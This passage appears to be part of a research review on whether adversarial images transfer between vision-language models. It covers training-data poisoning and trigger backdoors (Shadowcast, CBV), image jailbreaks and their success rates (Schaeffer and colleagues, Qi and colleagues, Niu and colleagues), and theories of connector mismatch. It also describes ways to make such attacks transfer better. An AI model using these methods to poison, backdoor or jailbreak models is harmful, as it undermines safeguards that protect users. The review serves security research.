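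An attacker who has the victim's encoder can therefore still fail. Jian and Yang attribute the failure to the kind of training, which is the obvious difference between the two experiments. They suggest that feature matching has limited effect in preference training because a written answer's meaning is finer-grained than a class label. But *Shadowcast* also trained on written answers, so their explanation can't account for the different results.

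A second baseline is further evidence against the explanation. If feature matching worked perfectly, the doctored photograph of Biden would have exactly the features of a photograph of Trump, and the pair would teach the model to prefer "Biden" to "Trump" when it sees Trump's features. Swapping the better and worse answers for genuine photographs of Trump teaches nearly the same thing. Jian and Yang did this too, and it succeeded 83.8%, 64.0% and 98.5% of the time on the three tasks, so a model can clearly learn the association through preference training.

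The problem is therefore more likely to be in the poisoned images. They may never have come close enough to their targets in Qwen3-VL's features, either because this encoder is harder to steer when pixel changes are limited to 8/255 or because the researchers tuned a competing method less carefully than their own. The paper gives no feature distances that would settle this. Preference training could still play a part, for example if it needs a closer match than instruction tuning does. Using the same feature-matched images in ordinary instruction tuning of Qwen3-VL-2B would separate the effect of the training method from that of the model.

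The training method may also explain why *BackdoorVLM* lists a score of 0.0% for *Shadowcast* on LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues trained with LoRA, but the benchmark fine-tunes all parameters by default. If that included the vision encoder, training could have restored the doctored pictures' Biden-like features, as happened in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with every layer trainable.

### Poisons that protect photographs

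People who alter their photographs to protect them need transfer even more than attackers do, since an attacker can pick one popular encoder and hope the target model uses it. Miao and colleagues alter each photograph so that the features leaving the connector move away from their original position and towards the opposite direction. They say that this can work across model families "when the protected data are generated separately for each target model", which is not transfer. When asked directly for private details, the models still identified people in protected photographs in 7.2% of cases for LLaVA-1.5, 8.3% for Qwen-VL and 11.2% for MiniGPT-v2. The paper gives no unprotected rates for Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, so the size of the improvement on those two is unknown.

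Their results on partial protection show why a transfer test would matter. With 80% of the training photographs protected, LLaVA-1.5 still identified people 50.7% of the time when given general requests for a description, against about 2% with full protection. A small share of unprotected photographs is therefore enough to undo much of the benefit, and a photograph altered for LLaVA-1.5 would be unprotected against Qwen-VL if the alteration failed to transfer.

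Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly in *To See is Not to Learn*. They compute each alteration on several source models at once, so that it depends less on any one model's peculiarities. The alteration makes the training example unusually easy to fit, so the model learns to rely on the alteration instead of the picture's content, and then does badly on ordinary pictures without it. They tested this on nine open models and six datasets, and report that it lowers performance even in a "no-box" setting, where the person protecting the data knows nothing about the model that someone will train on it.

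This result is encouraging for data owners but is weaker evidence about poisons like the Trump one. The method also inserts a short trigger into the text, since the researchers argue that protecting only the image leaves the model enough to learn from. Any model can read that trigger, whichever encoder it has, so success in the no-box setting may not come from the pixels. Making a model generally worse is also easier than teaching it one particular falsehood. An image-only version in the no-box setting would be a fairer comparison.

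### Triggers and other meanings of "black-box"

Trigger attacks are often claimed to succeed in black-box settings, but they require the attacker to alter the input again when the finished model is in use. Of these attacks, *CBV* comes closest to a real transfer test. Its attacker makes the poisoned pictures with CLIP and an image generator. Four different models trained on the resulting data gave the attacker's answer 84–88% of the time in captioning and 84–86% in question answering, but only for pictures that carried the trigger.

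The researchers count this as evidence of transfer, and in a sense it is, since CLIP was the only model that guided the poisons. But the test is easier than *Shadowcast*'s. The generator redraws the most important region of each picture without a small limit on how much each pixel can change, so it can make changes that would affect almost any encoder's output. The trigger also doesn't need to suit a particular encoder. In a captioning comparison, the standard trigger, which the attacker computes on CLIP, succeeded 84.3% of the time, while a plain noise pattern succeeded 74.2% of the time.

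*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared trigger attacks on three models, OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2. It mainly tested whether a trigger still works after a change of style, for instance when the attacker's training pictures look like expressionist paintings and the user's are ordinary photographs. Its score is in effect the attack's success rate after such a change divided by the rate without it, capped at 1. An attack that worked on 10% of pictures in both cases would score 1, so a high score on a second model doesn't mean that the attack usually succeeds there.

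The paper's supplementary material calls OpenFlamingo the white-box victim and the other two, Otter and BLIP-2, "black-box" models. But it lists the same CLIP encoder and language model for OpenFlamingo and Otter, and a larger encoder and a different language model for BLIP-2. The scores are consistent with this, as OpenFlamingo and Otter are within 0.03 of each other on every attack in the comparison. On BLIP-2, the score for DualKey, an attack whose image trigger Liang and colleagues optimized on CLIP, fell from 1.00 to 0.09 in one style and from 0.54 to 0.04 in the other, while the score for a fixed pattern blended across the whole picture stayed at 0.98. Liang and colleagues think BLIP-2 may be more robust because it has fewer trainable parameters. That could be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the blended pattern's score didn't fall.

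## The case that adversarial images do not transfer between vision-language models

The training images that Jian and Yang altered still worked on other models, though much less well than on the source model. Researchers who attack finished models have mostly had less success with transfer. They usually use jailbreak images, which a user shows to a model together with a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) made such images on 30 models and found that they hardly ever worked on any other model. The paper, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is the main evidence that adversarial images do not transfer between vision-language models.

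In NIST's terms, jailbreak images are evasion attacks, which leave the model unchanged. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor the other teams in this debate trained a model on their altered images, so none of them tested poisoning.

### How Schaeffer and colleagues made and scored the images

Schaeffer and colleagues took a list of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and adjusted a picture's pixels until the source model gave those answers a high probability. This method uses the whole model, whereas feature matching uses only the vision encoder. The picture doesn't have to look like anything, so its pixels can take any values. The same picture has to work for many requests, including ones that weren't used to make it.

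The requests came from three sets. The first, a standard collection called AdvBench, supplied 416 requests for making the images and 104 for testing them. The second was the same size and came from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked AI models. The researchers used other language models to generate the third, which has about 60,000 requests on 51 harmful topics.

Most of the models belong to Prismatic, a suite of open vision-language models with interchangeable parts. The encoder is CLIP or SigLIP, which both learned to match pictures with text, or SigLIP combined with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The language models include Vicuna and versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers tested more than 40 models, 18 of which they built themselves. Some pairs share either an encoder or a language model, but not both. Comparing these pairs can separate the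 effects of the two parts, which was impossible with the three models in *Shadowcast*.

Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone who wants to do harm). The researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so a score of 50% means an average rating of 3, not that half the attempts succeeded. They also tried two automatic classifiers but dropped them because the results often disagreed with the researchers' own judgement of the answers.

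### Shared encoders and shared language models

Every image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. None transferred to any other model, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. Changing the starting picture or the set of requests made no difference.

Attackers often try to improve transfer by optimizing an attack against several models at once, hoping that what fools all of them will also fool other models. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with three different groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests that weren't used to make it, but failed on every model outside the group. Optimizing for much longer didn't improve transfer. Oddly, an image optimized against eight models took about as many steps as an image optimized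 against one and fitted the harmful answers equally well.

The result for shared encoders matters most for poisoning. Schaeffer and colleagues describe Prismatic models as keeping their encoders frozen, so two models with the same encoder should compute the same features from a jailbreak image. Yet the image worked on one model and failed on the other. A feature-matching attacker could not get a closer match between encoders, and this match was still not enough for the jailbreak to transfer.

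The paper plots these scores without listing them, so the "little-to-no transfer" reported in its abstract is hard to quantify. A small effect could also go undetected, because success rates on many models varied by about 10 percentage points even without an attack.

### Near-copies of the source model

To find the point at which transfer begins, Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that differed in only one detail of their training. The first four had the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and connectors with identical starting values. The source model was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three were trained on the same data plus one or two further datasets. The jailbreak image raised the harmfulness score of these three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the source model.

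The attack also weakened as the model trained further on the same data. The researchers made an image on a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model, after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. After three passes the score was about 40%, against about 30% with no attack. That gap is no bigger than the random variation the researchers report elsewhere, so the image may have lost its effect entirely.

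Changing the order of training stopped transfer. A two-stage model follows the original LLaVA's training order, while a one-stage model skips the connector-only stage and performs just as well. An image that Schaeffer and colleagues made on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model with the same encoder, language model and initial connector.

They point out that the first stage in effect gives the connector a different starting point for the joint training. This suggests to them that transfer depends heavily on how the encoder's output enters the language model. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one two-stage model. Testing an image made on one two-stage model against another would show whether the number of stages itself matters, or whether any two connectors with different starting points end up incompatible.

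The researchers then grouped nine models: the one-stage model, its four later checkpoints, the three with extra data and the two-stage model. They picked one as the target and made images using one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as the number of source models grew, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. The two-stage model was again the exception, and even images made using all eight other models had no effect on it. Those eight were all one-stage models, and the difference between one-stage and two-stage models seems to be what matters for transfer.

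Jailbreak images can therefore transfer, but this helps an attacker only if they have several near-copies of the target model. Nobody outside the company has near-copies of a private commercial model, though they are easier to get for an open model that many people have fine-tuned. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker could not tell in advance which models would be close enough.

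### Earlier attempts

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a failure to transfer on a different task. Its images were meant to make a model answer any question with one fixed sentence, and only an exact match counted as a success. Images made on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, or vice versa.

An image made using LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2. InstructBLIP's encoder came from BLIP-2, so those two models probably had the same encoder. The researchers had even selected the run that came closest to working on BLIP-2.

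The image did have some effect on BLIP-2. The model's loss, which is higher when it assigns the attacker's sentence a lower probability, fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average over word pieces, the typical probability of each correct piece rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. That is still far too low to produce a whole sentence, so an exact-match score doesn't detect the increase. Bailey and colleagues also note that attacks which only change what a picture appears to show had transferred between models, while their own attack hides an instruction in the picture.

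Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, did find some transfer. They used 1,225 text prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies and measured the share of replies that an automatic tool rated as toxic in at least one of six ways. The table gives the percentage-point increase in that share over the same model without an attack.

| Source model | Increase on MiniGPT-4 | Increase on InstructBLIP | Increase on LLaVA |
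|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 (own image) | 23.3 | 8.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 17.6 | 27.1 (own image) | 11.4 |
| LLaVA | 10.0 | 12.3 | 43.1 (own image) |

Qi and colleagues call the increases on other models significant. Schaeffer and colleagues object that toxic text is not a full jailbreak, which has to give the user real help with a harmful request. The table also somewhat overstates transfer, because it reports the strongest of four versions of the attack for each pair of models.

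Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the finding that shared parts make no difference. Between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, a transferred image produced 54% of the increase achieved by the target's own image in one direction and 86% in the other. In the four pairings with LLaVA, it produced 20% to 45%. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the same encoder and, in this experiment, the same language model, Vicuna, while LLaVA had a different encoder and used Llama 2. Because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share both parts, we can't tell from the table which one helped. It may also be easier to push a model towards toxic language than to get useful instructions out of it, in which case a weak influence would show up in Qi and colleagues' score but not in Schaeffer and colleagues'.

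In an independent test, *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) found almost no transfer. They made images on MiniGPT-4 with both earlier methods and tried them with 1,445 harmful questions. On MiniGPT-4 itself, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.7% to 34.1% with Qi and colleagues' method and to 36.7% with Bailey and colleagues'. On five other models, the largest rise was 2.7 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5 and Fuyu gave fewer harmful answers with either image than with no attack. GPT-4V, OpenAI's commercial model, gave no harmful answers with either image. Chen and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP, where Qi and colleagues had seen the most transfer from MiniGPT-4.

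Most of these models were still vulnerable to other attacks through pictures. Chen and colleagues also put the request into the picture as readable text, which requires no source model. This raised Fuyu's rate from 8.7% to 34.9% and LLaVA-1.5's from 17.9% to 25.9%. Any model that can read can pick up words in a picture, much as any model can learn from a false caption, but a pattern of pixels computed on MiniGPT-4 seems to have had little effect on the others.

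### Models trained on pictures and text together

The models so far, except possibly GPT-4V and Fuyu, join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. Another design is a single network trained on images and text from the start. The model converts each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the network handles them as it handles words. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether jailbreak images transfer from Chameleon, at the time the only open model family with this design.

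Their best images, made on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, drew harmful answers to 72.5% of test requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. They drew none from the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has the older design, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80.

The larger Chameleon was a very hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests even without an attack. Adding a computed string of text to each request got it to answer 6.3% at best. LLaVA-1.6 is the more informative comparison. It answered 41.3% of the requests with the best text string, so an attack made on Chameleon could work on it, but these images did not. The text attacks were also erratic, and another string got answers to 7.5% of the requests, slightly fewer than with no attack.

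The evidence has another weakness. To compute the images, Rando and colleagues had to replace one step in Chameleon with an approximation, and they tried two versions of it. When they put the original step back, the success rate of images made with one version fell from 70.0% to 0.0% on the model they were made on. These images had little chance of working on a different model. Images made with the other version still succeeded 47.5% of the time, which makes them a fairer test of transfer, but they did no better on the other two models.

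*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares pictures and text more closely, because it returns to the Prismatic suite. It reports that text jailbreaks can transfer between Prismatic models, and it links image jailbreaks' failure to transfer to differences in how the models represent pictures internally. The models evidently share weaknesses that an attack can exploit, at least through text.

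### The degrees-of-freedom conjecture

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that pictures may transfer badly because they give the attacker too much freedom. Suppose a text attack adds $N$ tokens, each from a vocabulary of $V$. The number of possible attacks is $V^N$. For a well-known text attack that does transfer, $N$ is 20 and $V$ is at most about 160,000. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, each with 256 possible levels. The two totals are roughly

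$$V^N \approx 160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

There are so many possible images that an enormous number will jailbreak any given model. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of those would also jailbreak a second model, and nothing in the optimization favours that fraction, so the attacker ends up with an image that exploits quirks of the source model. Requiring the image to work on eight models rules out some of these images but still leaves far too many that would fail on another model.

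This would explain why eight models were no harder to jailbreak than one, and it fits a result from Bailey and colleagues. Their jailbreak images worked on 92% of new requests to the source model when each colour value could change by at most 8/255, but on only 64% when there was no limit. They suspect that the images made without a limit had fitted the training answers too closely. They tested new requests, not new models, but the problem may be the same.

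The size of the space can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images transfer between image classifiers even though an attacker has about $10^{185{,}000}$ possibilities for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with changes limited to 8/255. The kind of task presumably matters too, since a jailbreak has to steer a whole answer rather than one label. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the explanation based on size as a conjecture and did not test it. If they are right, restricting the pictures would help transfer more than adding source models. They suggest that reliable transfer may need better constraints or a different optimization.

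### The dispute with Niu and colleagues

Earlier in 2024, Niu, Ren and colleagues had reported strong transfer in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They made images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, using 25 harmful requests, and tested them on four other models with 100 new requests. They counted an answer as a success if it was direct and harmful, if it was partly about the request and partly about a harmful picture, or if it only repeated or reworded the request.

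| Model under attack | Reported success | Direct harmful answers only | Reported success, averaged over two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 59% | 42% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| InstructBLIP | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| LLaVA | 28% | 28% | 21% |

The successes in the first column combine results from two images made from different random starts, presumably by counting a request as a success if either image worked. That number may well matter to an attacker who can try several images. But this test is easier to pass than a test of one image, and the averages in the last column are noticeably lower.

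In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues offer five possible reasons why their results differ from those of Niu and colleagues. The most serious is that Niu and colleagues don't report a baseline for how often these four models answer the same requests when given an ordinary picture. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their own models, including a version of LLaVA-1.5, gave harmful answers about 25% of the time without any attack, which would account for nearly all of the 28% on LLaVA. Niu and colleagues' published example of a successful transfer is a request for a fake news story about a politician. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request without a picture, it wrote an almost identical story.

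The generous definition of success matters for two of the four models. If the two weaker kinds of answer are excluded, the success rate falls from 59% to 25% on MiniGPT-v2 and from 33% to 6% on InstructBLIP. Niu and colleagues also conclude that adding a third source model improves transfer, but for a single image it raised success by only 1 to 7 points. That gain could be due to chance, since Schaeffer and colleagues saw 10 points of variation without an attack.

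Schaeffer and colleagues' other two objections are weaker. They write that Niu and colleagues count any answer that doesn't open with a standard refusal as a success, even if it is nonsense. But Niu and colleagues' paper classes an answer that is irrelevant to the request as a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues may have relied on the code, since they complain that some papers in this field misdescribe their methods, but they don't say so here. They also write that the images started out as harmful pictures, such as a grenade, which could inflate a score that rewards describing the picture. Niu and colleagues, though, describe starting from plain grey for the type of image used in the transfer test.

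All of the successful attacks on mPLUG-Owl2 produced direct harmful answers, so the 59% success rate doesn't depend on how success is defined. But neither team reports the model's rate without an attack. Giving the four models the same 100 requests with an unaltered picture would take little effort and settle most of the dispute. On the available evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on LLaVA and InstructBLIP, but the mPLUG-Owl2 result could be real transfer.

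Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transfer attacks against vision-language models. They report that they mostly failed to find any despite serious efforts, and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since reported jailbreak images that make other models much more likely to give harmful answers, though the effect is smaller on commercial models. In the same paper, images made with Qi and colleagues' older method increased harmful answers little or not at all on average. The earlier failures therefore reflect the limits of particular attacks and do not show that vision-language models are immune to transferred images.

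## Why differences in internal representation may stop jailbreak images from transferring

Text jailbreaks often work on language models other than the one they were made on, and pictures that fool one image classifier often fool another. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Isha Gupta, Rylan Schaeffer and three colleagues try to explain why jailbreak images for vision-language models usually don't transfer. Two of the five had worked on the study that failed to find transferable jailbreak images.

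Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks by where the change enters the model. A data-space attack changes the input, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels that a classifier receives. A representation-space attack changes the numbers inside the network. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks can't unless the two models' internal representations are aligned. They treat jailbreak images as representation-space attacks because the language model never receives the pixels, only the vectors that the connector makes from them.

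### Two networks that give the same answers

The argument starts with a proof about a very simple network. The network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ features, $\phi(x)$, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the output is $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network holds the same information in different coordinates:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T}w$$

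$Q$ is any matrix with an inverse, such as a rotation. It cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{T} Q \, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore does the same harm to both networks. But suppose the attacker instead adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to the features. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde{w} \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$. The harm is equal only if $w \cdot Q\delta = w \cdot \delta$, which is false for most choices of $Q$.

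For example, take two features, $\phi(x) = (3, 5)$, with weights $w = (1, 0)$, so that the output is 3. Let $Q$ be a quarter turn clockwise. The second network then has features $(5, -3)$ and weights $(0, -1)$, which also give 3. Adding $\delta = (1, 0)$ to each network's features raises the first network's output to 4 but leaves the second's at 3.

To estimate how much harm usually survives, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The most harmful $\delta$ of a given length points in the same direction as $w$. The transfer ratio $R$, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$:

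$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

A random rotation points $w$ in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. LLaVA's connector passes vectors of 4,096 numbers to the language model, so $H = 4096$. The expected size of $R$ is then $\sqrt{2/(\pi \times 4096)}$, or about 0.012, which means the attack keeps about 1.2% of its effect on average. Half the time, the remaining effect pushes the output away from what the attacker wants.

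As $H$ grows, the chance of a large transfer falls exponentially, but the expected size of the transferred effect falls much more slowly. The paper's claim that the harm falls exponentially is therefore true only of the chance of a large transfer. At 4,096 dimensions, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is below three in a billion, but going from 1,024 dimensions to 4,096 only halves the expected size.

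### Copying a change from one network to another

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The classifiers had the same design and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 pictures of one class to another class. When they added the change to the pixels, it worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other classifiers. But it mostly failed on other classifiers when they added it to the features at a hidden layer, even if they had computed it on seven classifiers at once. Changes at the earliest layer they tried sometimes transferred, perhaps because separately trained networks differ least there.

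The pixel changes may have been too large for a fair comparison, with limits ranging from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about eight times the 8/255 that Xu and colleagues used in *Shadowcast*, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole image. A change that large could add a visible picture of the wrong object, which any classifier might recognize.

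For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker feeds directly into the model in place of words. They computed prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight models and tested them on other models that use vectors of the same length. The prompts rarely made another model's answers more harmful. Their effect was also inconsistent on the model used to compute them, which the researchers list as a limitation.

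Soft prompts did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model, the original and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. Gupta and colleagues used two measures of how similar the models were. Average cosine similarity compares each vector with its counterpart in the other model, number by number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, and rotating all of one model's vectors together doesn't change the result.

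| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Transferred consistently |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | From about 0.4 to 0.99 | Rarely transferred |

These results fit the proof. Some independent models had a high CKA but a cosine near zero, as we would expect if they organized information similarly in different coordinates. However, the CKA scores may be too high, because the formula in the paper doesn't subtract the average vector. Without that step, two unrelated models can score close to 1 just because each gives similar vectors to every input.

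*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found a similar pattern with harmless soft prompts, which are vectors that help a vision-language model locate objects. On another version of the same model, the vectors worked better than a written description of them on 18 of 20 datasets, but they still lost most of their benefit on models other than the one they came from.

The soft-prompt results also fit the conjecture that attacks transfer badly when the attacker has too much freedom. A soft prompt of 80 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, gives the attacker 327,680 values to adjust, while a text attack chooses a few dozen tokens at most. Soft-prompt and text attacks also differ in where they enter the model, so comparing them can't show which difference affects transfer.

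### The connector

Gupta and colleagues then tested text suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request, on 16 of the Prismatic vision-language models that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. They computed each suffix on two models and tried it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and the suffixes tended to work better when the language models came from the same family. They saw little sign that sharing a vision encoder helped, but the test used no images, so it doesn't show whether a shared encoder helps image attacks transfer.

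Gupta and colleagues also gave the models 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and compared the representations after the encoder, after the connector, and in the last layer of the language model. They report that no two models had similar representations after the connector, but that models sharing a language model had very similar ones in the last layer. They conclude that the connectors represent pictures in incompatible ways and that the language models realign those representations.

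If the connector stops jailbreak images from transferring, an attack that skips it should transfer better. Researchers took the connector's output for an image, used only the language model to compute a harmful change to that output, and applied the result to other models. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the connector is what blocks ordinary jailbreak images.

The theory does not easily explain this result, however, because a change added after the connector is a representation-space attack, yet it transferred at the point where the researchers had found no two models similar. One possible explanation is that they measured the vectors the connectors produce, while the attack depends on how the language models respond to those vectors. Two vision-language models built on the same language model could respond alike to the same vector even if their connectors represent a picture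 differently. This explanation also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that images did not transfer from a one-stage model to a two-stage model with the same encoder and language model.

Gupta and colleagues' later ICLR 2026 abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that connectors turn the same pixel change into perpendicular vectors in different models, and that aligning the models' representations restores the transfer of jailbreak images. Restoring transfer this way is better evidence of a cause than similarity scores alone. The abstract also calls the mismatch a natural defence. An attacker would presumably need access to the target model to work out the alignment.

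In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much connectors rearrange an encoder's features. For each picture, they listed the pictures with the most similar features before and after the connector, then counted how many appeared in both lists. About half of these neighbours changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. A rotation would have changed none of them, so these connectors do much more than rotate features.

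The connector can also improve image search. When Li and colleagues used the features to search for pictures of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL returned a correct match in its top five results 26% of the time after the connector, compared with 12% before it. LLaVA and Idefics2 got worse. The explanation requires that two connectors rearrange the same features in different ways, but the study doesn't show whether they do, because it examined each model separately.

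### An altered picture is also an input

An attacker who uses a jailbreak image changes pixels, which are the input to the whole model, so this is a data-space attack by Gupta and colleagues' own definition. But they call it a representation-space attack by analogy, based on how the image affects the language model. They compare this effect to "a Neuralink implant in a human brain".

Jailbreak images differ from the attack in the proof, where the attacker adds the same vector to both networks. With a jailbreak image, the attacker gives both models the same pixels, and each model computes its own vector from them. In the two-feature example, suppose a pixel change moves the first network's features from $(3, 5)$ to $(4, 5)$. The same change moves the second network's features from $(5, -3)$ to $(5, -4)$, and both outputs rise to 4. If two vision-language models differed only by a rotation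 after the connector, jailbreak images would therefore transfer perfectly between them.

A low cosine similarity after the connector therefore can't explain the failures. For internal differences to explain them, two connectors must respond to the altered picture in ways that differ by more than a change of coordinates, and their language models must fail to compensate. CKA is a better measure of such differences because it ignores rotation, and Gupta and colleagues found that it was high after the connector in some groups of models. They measured it on ordinary pictures, whereas a jailbreak image may not show anything recognizable. A more direct test would measure how differently the connectors in pairs of models respond to the same jailbreak image, and check whether the image transfers best between models whose connectors respond most similarly.

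Model-specific processing is evidently not enough to stop an attack from transferring. Text attacks can transfer between Llama, Gemma and Mistral, even though these models have different tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) and different vectors for their tokens. The later abstract overlooks these differences when it contrasts pictures with text, which it says enters through a shared tokenizer. Attacks can also transfer between image classifiers, which process pixels with different parameters from the first layer onwards.

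This explanation is harder to apply to Chameleon, which has no LLaVA-style connector and takes in images as tokens, much as it does text. Jailbreak images that Rando and colleagues made on the smaller Chameleon model still failed on the larger one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two models represent images too differently, but they did not test this. The failure may also have other causes, such as the larger model's very high refusal rate.

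In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have made images that transfer between vision-language models. Some of those images changed a picture's apparent meaning or provoked toxic language, and others targeted a particular answer. They suggest that jailbreak images meant to work for any request may be more brittle and therefore "more representation-space like". This reasoning is close to circular, because if an attack's failure to transfer is a reason to call it a representation-space attack, the theory can't be wrong about which attacks transfer.

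### How far real models differ from a rotation

Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, but for language models a rotation is a fairly good approximation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the direction inside each model that most strongly promotes a given word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions produced by the best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space. When they matched the words at random before fitting the rotation, the steering effect disappeared.

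The method also worked on a vision-language model. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only Llama model, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's features for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. When they placed two copies of a photograph side by side and changed the features of one half, the model named the new object in that half 92% of the time.

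An attacker with access to both models could therefore correct much of the mismatch in coordinates. But these results concern the meanings of single words, and a jailbreak may depend on features that models share less closely. The match was also much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Directions rotated between the two had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

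### Text jailbreaks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that similar representations help text jailbreaks transfer, although the account in its simplest form implies that text jailbreaks don't need them. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 language models and measured similarity by whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together. Jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar models and also between some dissimilar ones, so similarity helped but wasn't essential.

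The researchers then deliberately increased the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, mixing in some of the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pairing, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairings, jailbreaks made on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. Because the similarity measure ignores rotation, this suggests that text jailbreaks transfer better between models that organize information alike, even in different coordinates.

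A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Both are text, so entering through a shared input can't explain the difference. Instead, an attack seems to transfer to the extent that two models respond to it alike. Under that view, the connector matters because it can make two models respond differently to the same altered image, but image and text attacks differ only in degree.

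### Better attacks

Cui and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the way earlier researchers computed their images. They argue that the usual training objective creates a spiky loss landscape, in which small changes to the pixels can greatly change the loss, so the optimization finds an image that depends on peculiarities of the source model. They restricted the possible images and changed the objective to make the landscape smoother. Their images transferred better without any realignment of the target models' connectors, so a mismatch between connectors does not rule out transfer. The mismatch may still make transfer harder, if smoother optimization finds changes that more connectors respond to in the same way.

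Attacks that aim only to change what a picture appears to show are further evidence that differences in internal representation do not always prevent transfer. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes methods that make one picture resemble another in the features of several encoders at once, and notes that images altered using open models had already worked on commercial ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that an attack on vision encoders transferred strongly, disrupting captions and answers in a range of models that the attacker could not inspect.

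More demanding goals still seem to transfer badly. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested altered images against agents that use a vision-language model to operate a web browser. The researchers computed an image on one model and tried it unchanged on models from other families. The image shifted those models' confidence in their choices but didn't give the attacker reliable control over what the agents did.

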